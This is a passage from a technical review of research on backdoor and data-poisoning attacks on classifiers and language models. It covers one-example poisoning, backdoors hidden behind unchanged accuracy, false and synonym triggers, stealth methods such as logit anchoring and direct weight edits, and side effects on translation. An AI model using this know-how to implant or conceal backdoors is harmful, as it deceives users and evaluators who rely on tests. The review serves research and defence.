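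In these last results, an attack "works" in a weak sense. As the training set grows, the poisoned model's clean and triggered risks must stay within some constant multiple of a clean model's risk. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that this constant could be large. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the poisoned model's clean risk was always five times the clean model's.

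Wang and colleagues ran small experiments whose results agree with the theory. They simulated two classes with 100 training examples, 20% of them poisoned, and repeated each test 20 times. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. Error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance, but this direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two classes, so the simulation cannot show which property mattered. They also trained an image network on small photographs, using a square patch as the trigger. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, raised clean accuracy from 90% to 93% and attack success from 87% to 99%.

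But a stronger trigger does not always help the attacker. Wang and colleagues used the same trigger in training and testing. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) kept the test trigger fixed and varied only the training trigger. This may be more realistic, since an attacker can edit training images freely but can put only a small sticker on a real road sign. As the training trigger became stronger, clean accuracy rose, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell.

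The two-feature classifier shows why the attack weakens. If the poisoned training reviews have x₂ = 100, a weight of −0.1 is enough to make the classifier label them all "negative". With that weight, a test review with x₂ = 1 scores only 0.1 lower, so almost every favourable review is still labelled "positive".

Clean accuracy rises for a different reason. When the training trigger is weak, poisoned examples look much like ordinary examples with the wrong label, and they weaken what the model learns about the real task. A strong trigger makes them easy to separate from the rest. Flynn and colleagues show that the effect depends on the size of the training set. With far more examples than features, a weaker signal from the real task shrinks the weights but leaves nearly all the answers unchanged. With fewer examples, the weights also contain random error, which more easily outweighs a weaker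 signal. An analysis that assumed unlimited data would not show this loss of clean accuracy.

The proofs cover linear models on normally distributed data. Results averaged over 25 runs showed the same pattern in a deeper image network trained on two classes of photographs with 5% of the examples poisoned.

### One poisoned example

Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed poisoning rate and left open whether an attack could succeed when the poisoned share shrinks towards zero. Peinemann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned training example is enough. The attacker does not need to see the training data but has to know the training method and some general facts about the data, such as the number of examples and the maximum length of an input vector.

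The proof relies on the fact that in high-dimensional spaces, a random direction is almost perpendicular to most inputs. Clean examples therefore have little influence on how the model responds in that direction, so a single poisoned example can determine the response if it is large enough.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that clean and poisoned linear models give identical predictions on every clean input if clean data have no component in the direction of the poisoned example. This is the strongest guarantee about clean inputs in this literature. It holds because the poisoned model's weights split into two perpendicular parts, one fitted to the clean data and one to the poisoned example, and the second part adds nothing to the score of a clean input. To check this, the team added a feature to real datasets and set it to zero in every clean example. On 100 random test inputs, the two models'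 predictions matched to two decimal places.

In all other cases the guarantee is a version of the mixture bound. This includes ReLU networks, a common type of neural network whose units output zero when their input is negative, which the paper covers in its 2026 revision. With n training examples:

Clean risk ≤ mixture risk ÷ (1 − 1/n)

For 1,000 examples, the divisor is 0.999. The bound has no overlap term because an ordinary input has essentially no chance of matching one exact point. But the bound is low only if the mixture risk is low, and it does not show that the clean and poisoned networks give the same answers.

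The bound also describes a slightly different situation from the attack. It treats the training set as n random draws from a mixture in which one example in n is poisoned, and about 37% of such training sets would contain no poison. Peinemann and colleagues acknowledge this and note that raising the expected number of poisoned examples from one to a few would make an unpoisoned training set unlikely but slightly loosen the bound.

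They tested the attack on seven datasets, including spam emails, handwritten digits and photographs. One poisoned example produced a backdoor that worked on every classification input containing the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs mostly stayed the same but dropped modestly in some cases. But on one set of photographs, the test-time trigger's vector was about four times as long as that of the largest ordinary image, so an image with the trigger added would probably not be a valid photograph.

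The proof for ReLU networks requires very wide layers, no constant (bias) terms and weights that stay close to their random starting values. Large language models do not meet these conditions, so the proof does not imply that one document could backdoor a model that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250.

### Other tasks

All these results concern a single distribution of ordinary inputs. The definition of memorization capacity requires the model to agree with the true rule on inputs from D and allows any answer elsewhere. The bounds on clean error and clean risk likewise apply to averages over the clean version of the data that the attacker poisoned. If those data are film reviews, the results don't limit the model's errors in translation or the trigger's effect on a sentence to be translated.

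The two-feature classifier fits the theory perfectly. Its weight of −10 on x₂ doesn't reduce accuracy on film reviews, but it causes errors on a quarter of product reviews. A direction that one task doesn't use may be important for another, and this seems a real possibility in a language model because it handles so many tasks.

Even if the clean data include the auxiliary task, the theory gives only a weak guarantee of accuracy on it. Pretraining text, for example, usually includes some translation. Suppose translation makes up 0.1% of the clean examples and poisoning raises the overall clean error by 0.05 percentage points. If all the extra errors occur in translation, the error rate there rises by 0.05 ÷ 0.001, or 50 percentage points.

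## What changes can an unchanged accuracy score hide?

A backdoored model can have the same clean accuracy as a clean model and still answer many questions differently, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out in the average. It can also make errors on ordinary inputs that resemble the trigger, but test sets contain so few of these inputs that the errors hardly affect the score.

### Equal scores from different answers

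Suppose a clean model and a backdoored model classify the same 1,000 film reviews, and each gets 920 right.

| | Backdoored model right | Backdoored model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model right | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Clean model wrong | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Forty reviews went from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right, so the models disagree on 80 reviews, as many as each gets wrong. A company that replaced one model with the other would get the same accuracy but 40 new mistakes, perhaps on inputs it had already checked.

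Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, give the example of a chatbot trained to return the greeting "happy new year". Its average quality might not change, but it might start wishing people a happy new year when they write "I am happy".

*How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between global and instance-wise consistency. A backdoored model has global consistency if overall measures such as clean accuracy stay close to the clean model's. It has instance-wise consistency if its output on each clean input stays close to the clean model's. The two models in the example have the same accuracy but poor instance-wise consistency.

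### Measures of instance-wise consistency

A classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Let sᵢ and pᵢ be the clean model's logit and probability for label i, and sᵢ* and pᵢ* the backdoored model's. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* uses these measures, each summed over the labels and averaged over clean inputs:

- Logit distance = Σ (sᵢ* − sᵢ)²
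- Probability distance = Σ (pᵢ* − pᵢ)²
- KL divergence = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ pᵢ*)

The paper also reports values labeled as Jensen-Shannon divergence. Some are above 1.5, but Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 in these units, so the values are probably averages of the KL divergence in both directions.

These measures respond to different changes, as three invented cases with two labels show.

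| Logits before and after | Answer | Logit distance | Probability distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) to (5, 3) | Same | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) to (1, 0) | Same | 9 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| (0.2, −0.2) to (−0.2, 0.2) | Different | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the first case, both logits rise by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. In the second, the model becomes less confident but gives the same answer. The answer changes only in the third case, which has the smallest logit distance. Testers who care about changed answers therefore have to count them directly.

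The last measure, which comes from *Neural Network Surgery*, is the Pearson correlation between the two models' scores on individual inputs. In classification, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If both models have accuracy p, the correlation has a simple form:

Correlation = 1 − disagreement ÷ [2p(1 − p)]

Here, disagreement is the share of inputs that exactly one model gets right. The correlation is 1 if both models make their mistakes on the same inputs, and 0 if their mistakes overlap only as often as they would by chance. In the example, the correlation is 1 − 0.08 ÷ (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), or 0.46.

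The same correlation can reflect very different amounts of change, depending on accuracy. A correlation of 0.46 corresponds to disagreement on 8% of inputs at 92% accuracy, but on about 23% at 70% accuracy. The correlation also misses some changes in tasks with more than two labels, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

### How many answers changed

*Neural Network Surgery* trained a backdoor into BERT models already fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Ordinary poisoning adjusted all 110 million parameters, while another method adjusted only 1,000. Attack success was at least 99.5% in all four cases below. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and the correlation.

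| Reviews | Parameters changed | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Correlation | Right on one model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 110 million | 93.59% | 93.26% | 0.697 | 3.7% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.59% | 93.49% | 0.941 | 0.7% |
| SST-2 | 110 million | 92.03% | 90.14% | 0.511 | 8.0% |
| SST-2 | 1,000 | 92.03% | 92.09% | 0.920 | 1.2% |

With ordinary poisoning on IMDB, accuracy fell by 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant over three runs. On a test set of 25,000 reviews, this is a net loss of about 80 correct answers, but the correlation implies that about 510 reviews went from right to wrong and about 420 from wrong to right.

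The team explains the benefit of changing few parameters with a theorem about the perceptron, a linear classifier like the two-feature example described earlier. The theorem concerns the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. If training may change m of a perceptron's d weights, then under some technical conditions:

m ≤ VC dimension ≤ 2(m + 1) log₂[ed ÷ (m + 1)]

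For 10 weights out of a million, the upper limit is about 394. This restricts the patterns of answers that training can produce, but a small change in the model can still affect many inputs. In the two-feature example, changing a single weight caused errors on a quarter of product reviews. The choice of parameters also matters. When the team adjusted 100,000 randomly chosen parameters of the IMDB model, clean accuracy dropped to 65.7% and the attack succeeded only 55.8% of the time.

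Text generation may be less stable than classification. The same study trained a dialogue model to give a harmless new response rather than implanting a backdoor. The model's average BLEU score fell only from 0.165 to 0.160, but its scores on individual inputs before and after training had a correlation of just 0.157. Any rewording can change BLEU, so the low correlation does not mean that most replies became worse.

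*How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* proposes logit anchoring, which penalizes any change in the model's logits on clean inputs during backdoor training. This table compares it with ordinary poisoning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The clean model's accuracy was 94.72%, and attack success was above 97% throughout.

| Training data and starting point | Method | Clean accuracy | KL divergence | Correlation | Right on one model only |
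|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 images, clean model | Ordinary | 93.58% | 0.071 | 0.697 | 3.4% |
| 640 images, clean model | Anchoring | 94.41% | 0.014 | 0.859 | 1.5% |
| All images, clean model | Ordinary | 94.79% | 0.051 | 0.739 | 2.6% |
| All images, clean model | Anchoring | 94.93% | 0.023 | 0.822 | 1.7% |
| All images, random weights | Ordinary | 94.74% | 0.193 | 0.547 | 4.5% |

The third row shows the clearest case of hidden change. The backdoored model gets about 7 more of the 10,000 test images right than the clean model, but it gets there by correcting about 133 of the clean model's mistakes and making about 126 new ones. These experiments used a poisoning rate of 50%, far higher than in most of the studies that measured clean accuracy, so lower rates might change fewer answers.

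Some of the changes in the paper are visible in the accuracy score. With only 64 IMDB reviews to train on, ordinary poisoning reduced clean accuracy from 93.59% to 78.91%. The results on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, show why correlations are hard to compare across tasks. Ordinary poisoning with 640 images gave a higher correlation there than on CIFAR-10, 0.775 against 0.697. But the clean model was right on only 78.79% of CIFAR-100 images, and on about 8% of images one model was right and the other wrong, more than twice the share on CIFAR-10.

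### Disagreement between clean models

Two clean models can also disagree. Changing the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples, produces a model that makes somewhat different mistakes, even if its accuracy is the same. Disagreement between a clean and a backdoored model is evidence of a side effect only if it exceeds this ordinary variation:

Disagreement due to the backdoor = disagreement between clean and backdoored models − disagreement between two clean models

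The right pair of clean models to compare depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. If the attacker trained the model from random weights, the control is a second clean model trained with a different seed. If the attacker further trained a clean model, the control is that same clean model after an equal amount of further training without poison. Neither of the 2021 papers reports such a comparison, so their figures combine the effect of the poison with the effect of additional or different training.

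*How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* used a second clean network of the same design to guide the training of some backdoored models. The paper reports this network's accuracy, 94.55%, but not its agreement with the first clean network.

Its CIFAR-10 results suggest that the missing control matters. The two models trained on all the images with ordinary poisoning differ in accuracy by only 0.05 points. The one that started from the clean model's weights differs from the clean model in correctness on 2.6% of images, and the one that started from random weights on 4.5%. Both received poisoned data, so the starting point and the course of training probably account for much of the gap. The backdoor would account for only 0.3 points of the 4.5% if two clean models with different seeds differed in correctness on 4.2% of images, but for 2.0 points if they differed on 2.5%.

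One pair of clean models would give only a rough baseline, because disagreement varies between pairs and, like accuracy, has sampling error. Five clean models would give ten pairs, although pairs that share a model are not independent.

The total number of changed predictions can also hide a shift towards one label. Between two clean sentiment classifiers of similar accuracy, about as many predictions should change from "negative" to "positive" as the other way. A backdoor might leave the total the same but push most of the changes towards the attacker's label. Comparing the changes label by label would reveal this.

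### False triggers

Some of the changed answers may occur because an input resembles the trigger, as with the mistaken switches to German in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, introduced a measure for such mistakes, the false-trigger rate. For a word or phrase that is not the real trigger:

False-trigger rate = inputs containing the phrase that the model gives the attacker's label ÷ all inputs containing the phrase

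Both counts include only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label. Few test inputs contain any particular phrase, so Yang and colleagues add the phrase to every eligible input, which also lets them compare phrases on the same inputs. For a trigger made of several words, they average the rates for parts of it that people might write.

The experiment used a BERT classifier trained on IMDB reviews. The backdoor trigger was a neutral 14-word sentence about going to see a film. The table shows how often the clean and backdoored models gave the attacker's label when reviews contained the whole sentence or a shorter version of it.

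| Text added to the review | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger | 6.21% | 95.97% | 89.76 |
| 8 words, mentioning friends | 6.90% | 94.41% | 87.51 |
| 7 words, mentioning last weekend | 6.70% | 92.65% | 85.95 |
| 9 words, mentioning a cinema | 5.77% | 39.59% | 33.82 |

Clean accuracy was 93.46% for the clean model and 93.41% for the backdoored one, yet two ordinary remarks about watching a film activated the backdoor almost as well as the full trigger. The longest fragment of the trigger was the least effective, so the number of matching words does not determine the effect.

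A short calculation shows why the accuracy score misses this:

Loss of accuracy = share of test inputs affected × increase in false-trigger rate

Suppose that 1 in 2,000 test reviews is outside the attacker's class and contains the fragment about friends. Accuracy would then fall by 0.0005 × 87.51, or about 0.04 percentage points, which is about 11 reviews in 25,000. A service that classified 10 million reviews, with the same share affected, would make about 4,400 more mistakes, all affecting people who used that phrase.

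The number of people affected would depend on both the false-trigger rate and how often people write the phrase. Adding the same words to every review may also make the text less natural than what a reviewer would write. The clean model's low rates show that the added words have little effect without the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to its internal representation of the text. In the backdoored model's last layer, the representation used for classification drew mostly on the trigger words, and a fragment of the trigger still received a large share of the weight. They illustrate this possible mechanism with example reviews. They also developed a training method that makes a backdoor respond much less to fragments of its trigger, so a low false-trigger rate is not evidence that a model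 is clean.

### Partial triggers and synonyms

Raghuram and colleagues ran similar tests on FLAN-T5-small, a language model trained to follow instructions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on IMDB and Yelp reviews, and the poisoned reviews ended with the trigger "Give your honest opinion". The table shows how often the model labelled negative reviews "positive" when they contained the trigger or an altered version of it. The first row is for a model fine-tuned on the same datasets without poison and tested with the full trigger.

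| Phrase added | SST2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full phrase, no poison | 16.45% | 6.98% | 4.54% | 6.30% |
| Full phrase | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| "Give your honest" | 90.68% | 46.52% | 50.45% | 56.41% |
| "honest opinion" | 87.94% | 32.98% | 38.24% | 39.00% |
| "Give your opinion" | 64.47% | 24.15% | 17.75% | 21.95% |
| "truthful" for "honest" | 99.67% | 96.42% | 93.56% | 93.35% |
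| "sincere" for "honest" | 99.78% | 95.74% | 96.65% | 95.78% |
| "candid" for "honest" | 95.61% | 74.09% | 66.70% | 67.17% |

Removing "honest" reduced the rate on IMDB to 24%, but replacing it with "truthful" kept the rate at 96%, so the remaining words cannot explain most of the synonym's effect. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model represents the synonyms similarly.

The paper's other trigger, "tell me seriously", gave more uneven results. In a model fine-tuned on SST2, the full phrase worked on 99.23% of negative SST2 reviews, but "seriously" alone worked on only 20.94%. Replacing "seriously" with "earnestly" gave a rate of 97.48%, and replacing it with "sincerely" gave 90.68%. The paper's text also lists "solemnly" as a successful substitute, but the rate in its results is only 16.34%. A tester who tried only "solemnly" would have concluded that the backdoor required the exact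 phrase.

The trigger's position also affected how often it worked. A model trained with this phrase at the end of reviews responded to it 99.23% of the time there but 35.20% of the time at random positions. A model trained with the phrase after the tenth word responded to it 84.87% of the time in that position and 96.60% of the time at the end. The training examples therefore do not always show which inputs will activate a backdoor most reliably.

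Raghuram and colleagues did not test the altered phrases on an unpoisoned model, so the first row of the table is only an approximate control. Some of the "positive" answers may be ordinary mistakes, particularly where the rates on SST2 are mid-range.

### Unseen variants of an image trigger

In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image classifier trained on one trigger would also respond to a family of variants. They compared attack success for the training trigger with average success for variants absent from the training data, and called the drop between the two the trigger generalization gap. The tests covered five datasets, five network designs and three poisoning rates. At a 1% poisoning rate, average success for the unseen variants ranged from 92.9% to 99.9%, and the gap never exceeded 3.5 percentage points.

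The attacker selected these variants using a separate model, so the high rates do not measure how often an ordinary image would activate the backdoor by accident. This table gives results for different ways of choosing variants on CIFAR-10, again with 1% of the training images poisoned.

| Trigger at test time | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Training trigger | 99.5% |
| Variants from a trained generator | 97.1% |
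| Random variants, filtered by their effect on a separate model | 93.5% |
| Random variants from the same restricted range, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Variants from outside that range | 10.1% |

Even without filtering, three-quarters of attempts with random variants succeeded, so the backdoor did not depend on one exact pattern. But the attacker also chose the range those variants came from. The paper describes the 10.1% in the last row as close to chance. With ten classes, a harmless pattern would score about 10% only if the test included images already in the attacker's class, which the paper's definition excludes. Either the variants from outside that range disrupted classification, or the calculation wrongly included images from the attacker's class.

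In this configuration, clean accuracy was 1.1 points lower than for a benign model trained the same way. Across all configurations, the drop ranged from 0.3 to 5.3 points, so the backdoor's effect was sometimes visible in the accuracy score.

Feng and colleagues explain the results through the network's internal representations. Images with the training trigger form a cluster in a region that the network assigns to the attacker's label. A variant should also work if it moves images close enough to the centre of that cluster:

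Distance from the centre < lead ÷ (2L)

The lead is the gap at the centre between the score for the attacker's label and the next-highest score. L is the most that any label's score can change per unit of distance. The factor of 2 is needed because the attacker's label can lose points while a rival gains them. For example, with a lead of 10 and L equal to 1, every variant that keeps images within 5 units of the centre will work. Two triggers can therefore look different to a person and have the same effect on the network. The team does not estimate a global value of L for its networks, so the condition offers an explanation of the pattern but does not predict numerically which variants will work.

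## Does a backdoor weaken other tasks, such as translation, when the trigger is absent?

Language models often do worse on other tasks after an attacker fine-tunes a backdoor into them, with some of the largest losses in translation. However, fine-tuning on one narrow task can cause such losses even without poisoned data. Researchers who have compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data have mostly found small differences.

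### Twelve backdoored models

Kandpal and colleagues set the pattern for these tests. They started from GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J 6B, three open language models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters. From each they made four backdoored versions, one for each target task:

- SST2: judging whether a film review is positive or negative
- AG News: sorting news articles into four topics
- DBPedia: sorting encyclopedia articles into 14 categories
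- TREC: sorting questions into six types by the answer they call for

Each version used the other three classification tasks and German-to-English translation as auxiliary tasks. The team chose one random token as the trigger and inserted it at a random point in the text.

They fine-tuned with one prompt format per task and tested with others. A model that had learned to fill in a label after "Sentiment:" might, for example, have to complete a sentence about whether the reviewer would recommend the film. Fine-tuning minimized this quantity:

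Loss = classification loss on clean and triggered examples + λ × distance from the original weights

To protect the model's other abilities, the second term penalizes moving away from the original model, with λ setting the size of the penalty. In a separate test on film reviews, the penalty helped the backdoor work with unfamiliar prompts. That test measured only attack success, so it is unclear how much the penalty helped the auxiliary tasks.

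This table gives the target-task results. The figures in brackets are changes from the original model, in percentage points.

| Target task | Measure | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Attack success | 48% (+17) | 99% (+95) | 100% (+97) |
| SST2 | Clean accuracy | 89% (+9) | 84% (+18) | 91% (−1) |
| AG News | Attack success | 62% (+28) | 90% (+50) | 59% (+49) |
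| AG News | Clean accuracy | 79% (+14) | 60% (+13) | 77% (−5) |
| DBPedia | Attack success | 2% (+1) | 9% (+8) | 81% (+78) |
| DBPedia | Clean accuracy | 15% (−24) | 87% (+22) | 94% (+19) |
| TREC | Attack success | 59% (+58) | 37% (+37) | 100% (+98) |
| TREC | Clean accuracy | 69% (+20) | 71% (+53) | 86% (+32) |

Clean accuracy rose in nine of the 12 cases, but attack success reached 90% in only four. Both rates depend on the prompt. When the team tried 12 unfamiliar prompts for film reviews, the ones that gave higher clean accuracy also tended to give higher attack success. GPT-J's backdoor worked more than 90% of the time with every prompt.

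### Translation and the other auxiliary tasks

The next table gives the BLEU scores for German-English translation without the trigger. The percentages show how much of the original model's score each backdoored version kept.

| Target task | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.69 | 24.25 | 28.51 |
| SST2 | 11.90 (67%) | 21.66 (89%) | 11.76 (41%) |
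| AG News | 14.63 (83%) | 19.11 (79%) | 19.02 (67%) |
| DBPedia | 15.64 (88%) | 22.10 (91%) | 19.89 (70%) |
| TREC | 17.95 (101%) | 22.90 (94%) | 20.63 (72%) |

GPT-J was the best translator of the three models before the attack, but afterwards it scored below GPT-Neo 2.7B for every target task. Its size may not be the reason, since GPT-J also differs from the GPT-Neo models in design, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

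Kandpal and colleagues write that the loss on auxiliary tasks is often small and that most models keep at least 75% of their original performance. Of the 48 auxiliary scores, 39 are at least 75% of the original. Eight of the nine lower scores are from GPT-J, which falls below that level on translation every time. Seven of the 12 models keep at least 75% on all four auxiliary tasks.

Accuracy on the auxiliary classification tasks rose in 16 of 36 cases. Each cell below gives the change in percentage points for the 1.3B, 2.7B and 6B models, in that order.

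| Target task | SST2 | AG News | DBPedia | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | – | +7, +13, −22 | −1, +5, +1 | −1, +1, −1 |
| AG News | −8, −6, −17 | – | +15, +9, −25 | −8, +8, −16 |
| DBPedia | −17, −14, −32 | −7, +12, −4 | – | −4, +11, +1 |
| TREC | −8, −14, −14 | +14, +14, −6 | +17, +8, +10 | – |

Nine of the 16 gains were in GPT-Neo 2.7B, which started with low accuracy. Before fine-tuning, it classified only 47% of news articles and 18% of questions correctly. Random guessing among six equally common question types would get about 17% of questions right. Learning to answer with a label during fine-tuning may have helped it on the other classification tasks.

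Accuracy on film reviews, by contrast, fell in all nine cases, and the 75% standard understates the loss. After fine-tuning on DBPedia, GPT-Neo 2.7B dropped from 66% to 52%. It met the standard because it kept 79% of its original accuracy, but guessing between two equally common labels gives 50%, so its lead over guessing shrank from 16 points to 2.

All these scores come from inputs without the trigger. Kandpal and colleagues report no auxiliary results with the trigger present, so their study cannot show spread. *BadEngram* (2026) does include that condition. It tested a backdoor that affects the refusal of harmful requests, using 100 unrelated factual questions. The clean model answered 87% correctly without the trigger and 90% with it. The backdoored model answered 84% and 89%. Using the formula for spread from the start of the report:

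Spread due to the backdoor = (84 − 89) − (87 − 90) = −2 points

The negative sign means the trigger did no harm here. The backdoored model's 3-point deficit without the trigger is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, so the test could easily have missed a modest loss.

### Forgetting without poison

Kandpal and colleagues compared each backdoored model with the original model before fine-tuning, so the 16.75 BLEU points that GPT-J lost with the film-review backdoor reflect the combined effects of fine-tuning and poison. The study does not include a GPT-J model fine-tuned in the same way on film reviews without poison, which would separate the two effects.

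Fine-tuning alone can do this kind of damage. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities during later training catastrophic forgetting. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on clean data for a task called RTE. The model had to answer "True" or "False" depending on whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on other tasks, with four solved examples in the prompt.

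| Test | Original | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CB (a task similar to RTE), accuracy | 51.79% | 82.14% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge), exact answers | 19.02% | 0.11% |
| English-German translation, BLEU | 8.83 | 0.00 |
| English-Romanian translation, BLEU | 3.92 | 0.00 |

The model had not necessarily lost its knowledge of German, but after 500 steps of fine-tuning, more than 99% of its outputs on English-German prompts were "True" or "False". Wang, Si and colleagues call this format specialization, meaning that the model applies the output format of its fine-tuning task to everything.

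To test when the model learns the format, they shuffled the labels in the training data. The shuffled data still taught the model to answer "True" or "False", but not which answer was right. At the start of fine-tuning, the real and shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, so the model mostly learned the format first and the task afterwards.

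The team also found a way to prevent part of the damage. They first trained a small set of extra parameters to learn the format, then fine-tuned the model with these attached, and removed them for other tasks. The model still reached 92.8% on RTE. Its TriviaQA score was 18.66%, almost the original figure, so format explains nearly all of that loss. English-German BLEU recovered to only 3.69, or 42% of the original. Either the extra parameters did not learn the whole format, or fine-tuning also harmed translation in some other way.

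The GPT-J results are less extreme, since even the worst version kept 41% of its BLEU score. That version may have printed a label in place of some translations, translated everything somewhat worse, or both. Reading a sample of the outputs would show which happened, but the scores alone do not.

Fine-tuning can also hurt translation when translation is the training task. *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning* (2023), which involved no poisoning, found that models fine-tuned to translate did worse when the prompt contained five solved examples than when it contained none. The drop was larger in specialized fields, where examples should help most. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that translation from Kurdish and Bemba into English got slightly worse after every kind of fine-tuning tested.

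Some of Kandpal and colleagues' results also suggest forgetting. With DBPedia as the target task, the backdoors in the two GPT-Neo models worked only 2% and 9% of the time with the test prompts, yet both models lost about 2 BLEU points. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia labels is a simpler explanation for this loss than the backdoors, although a backdoor that rarely works could still do damage.

### Why generation may suffer more than classification

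Fine-tuning on one classification task gives a model practice in the format of other classification tasks, but it makes the model worse at translation because a translation looks nothing like a one-word label. Fine-tuning on translation can also hurt classification. When Wang, Si and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on English-French translation, its accuracy on the classification task CB fell from 51.79% to 32.14%. Its English-German BLEU score also fell, from 8.83 to 0.18, possibly because the model had learned to write French whatever the prompt asked for.

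Classification scoring also hides damage. Kandpal and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the allowed label words. Suppose a damaged model gives an irrelevant word a probability of 97%, "positive" 2% and "negative" 1%. The tester records "positive", which may well be correct. In translation, the model would probably output the irrelevant word and then use it as context for every later word.

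BLEU then magnifies small losses because it rewards sequences of up to four words. As a rough model, suppose each word of the output matches the reference independently with probability q. The share of matching n-word sequences is then qⁿ. With equal weights and no brevity penalty:

BLEU = (q × q² × q³ × q⁴)^(1/4) = q^2.5

If q falls from 60% to 50%, BLEU falls from 27.9 to 17.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, so losing a sixth of the matching words lowers the score by more than a third. BLEU can also fall to zero, whereas a classifier that guesses still gets some answers right. For both reasons, keeping 70% of a BLEU score is not equivalent to keeping 70% of an accuracy score.

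### A backdoor without broad fine-tuning

If forgetting causes most of the damage, a method that adds a backdoor while changing little else should not affect other tasks. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with directly editing a small share of the weights in three layers. The formula for the edit includes a term that preserves the layers' responses to other inputs. The target task was SST2, and each method used 15 example reviews.

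The comparison also included logit anchoring, which penalizes changes in a model's outputs on clean inputs. The table gives scores without the trigger on two unrelated tasks: ZSRE, which tests factual knowledge, and CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, ZSRE | GPT-2 XL, CoQA | GPT-J, ZSRE | GPT-J, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.10% | 44.50% | 38.88% | 55.60% |
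| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.82% | 33.40% | 24.84% | 37.50% |
| Fine-tuning with logit anchoring | 30.37% | 34.63% | 25.16% | 36.73% |
| Direct edit | 34.09% | 44.30% | 38.57% | 55.50% |

The edited models responded to the trigger on every test review and lost at most 0.3 points on the unrelated tasks, so a backdoor can work without weakening a model's other abilities. Li and colleagues attribute the losses after fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. This is plausible, but they too compared the models only with the originals. Fine-tuning on 15 clean reviews would have tested the explanation directly.

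Logit anchoring gave little or no protection on these tasks, although it had kept outputs stable in the earlier experiments. This is probably because it keeps outputs stable only on the clean inputs in the training data, which here were film reviews. The theoretical guarantees described earlier have the same limit.

More training data did not consistently make the damage worse. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL lost 25% of its CoQA score after training on 15 reviews and 29% after training on all 67,349. GPT-J scored higher on CoQA with the full dataset (40.20%) than with 15 reviews (37.50%). Li and colleagues suggest that more data does more harm because it changes the weights more, but this explanation fits only the GPT-2 XL results.

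### Recent tests on broad benchmarks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly test backdoored models on general benchmarks, often MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Many still use the original model as the baseline. Examples include *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for targeted poisoning, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), which studies backdoor removal. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) examines backdoors that pass from one model to another trained on its outputs.

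| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Difference from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonForge* | 12 language models | MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge | 1.0 point on average in either direction, 3.4 at most |
| *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* | Six Qwen3, Llama and Gaperon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy | No catastrophic forgetting |
| *Pay Attention to the Triggers* | Llama 2 with several kinds of backdoor | MMLU | At most about 1 point lower, except one model about 8 points lower |

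In *PoisonForge*, 16 of the 36 scores rose slightly, which looks more like noise than damage. The exception in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* scored 38% on MMLU, about a sixth below the clean model's 46%, although the paper describes all its backdoored models as performing at about the same level.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested backdoors that leak a user's fine-tuning data and found no loss on MMLU. The backdoored models did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The paper suggests that backdoor training may improve instruction following, but clean training on similar requests might have produced the same gain.

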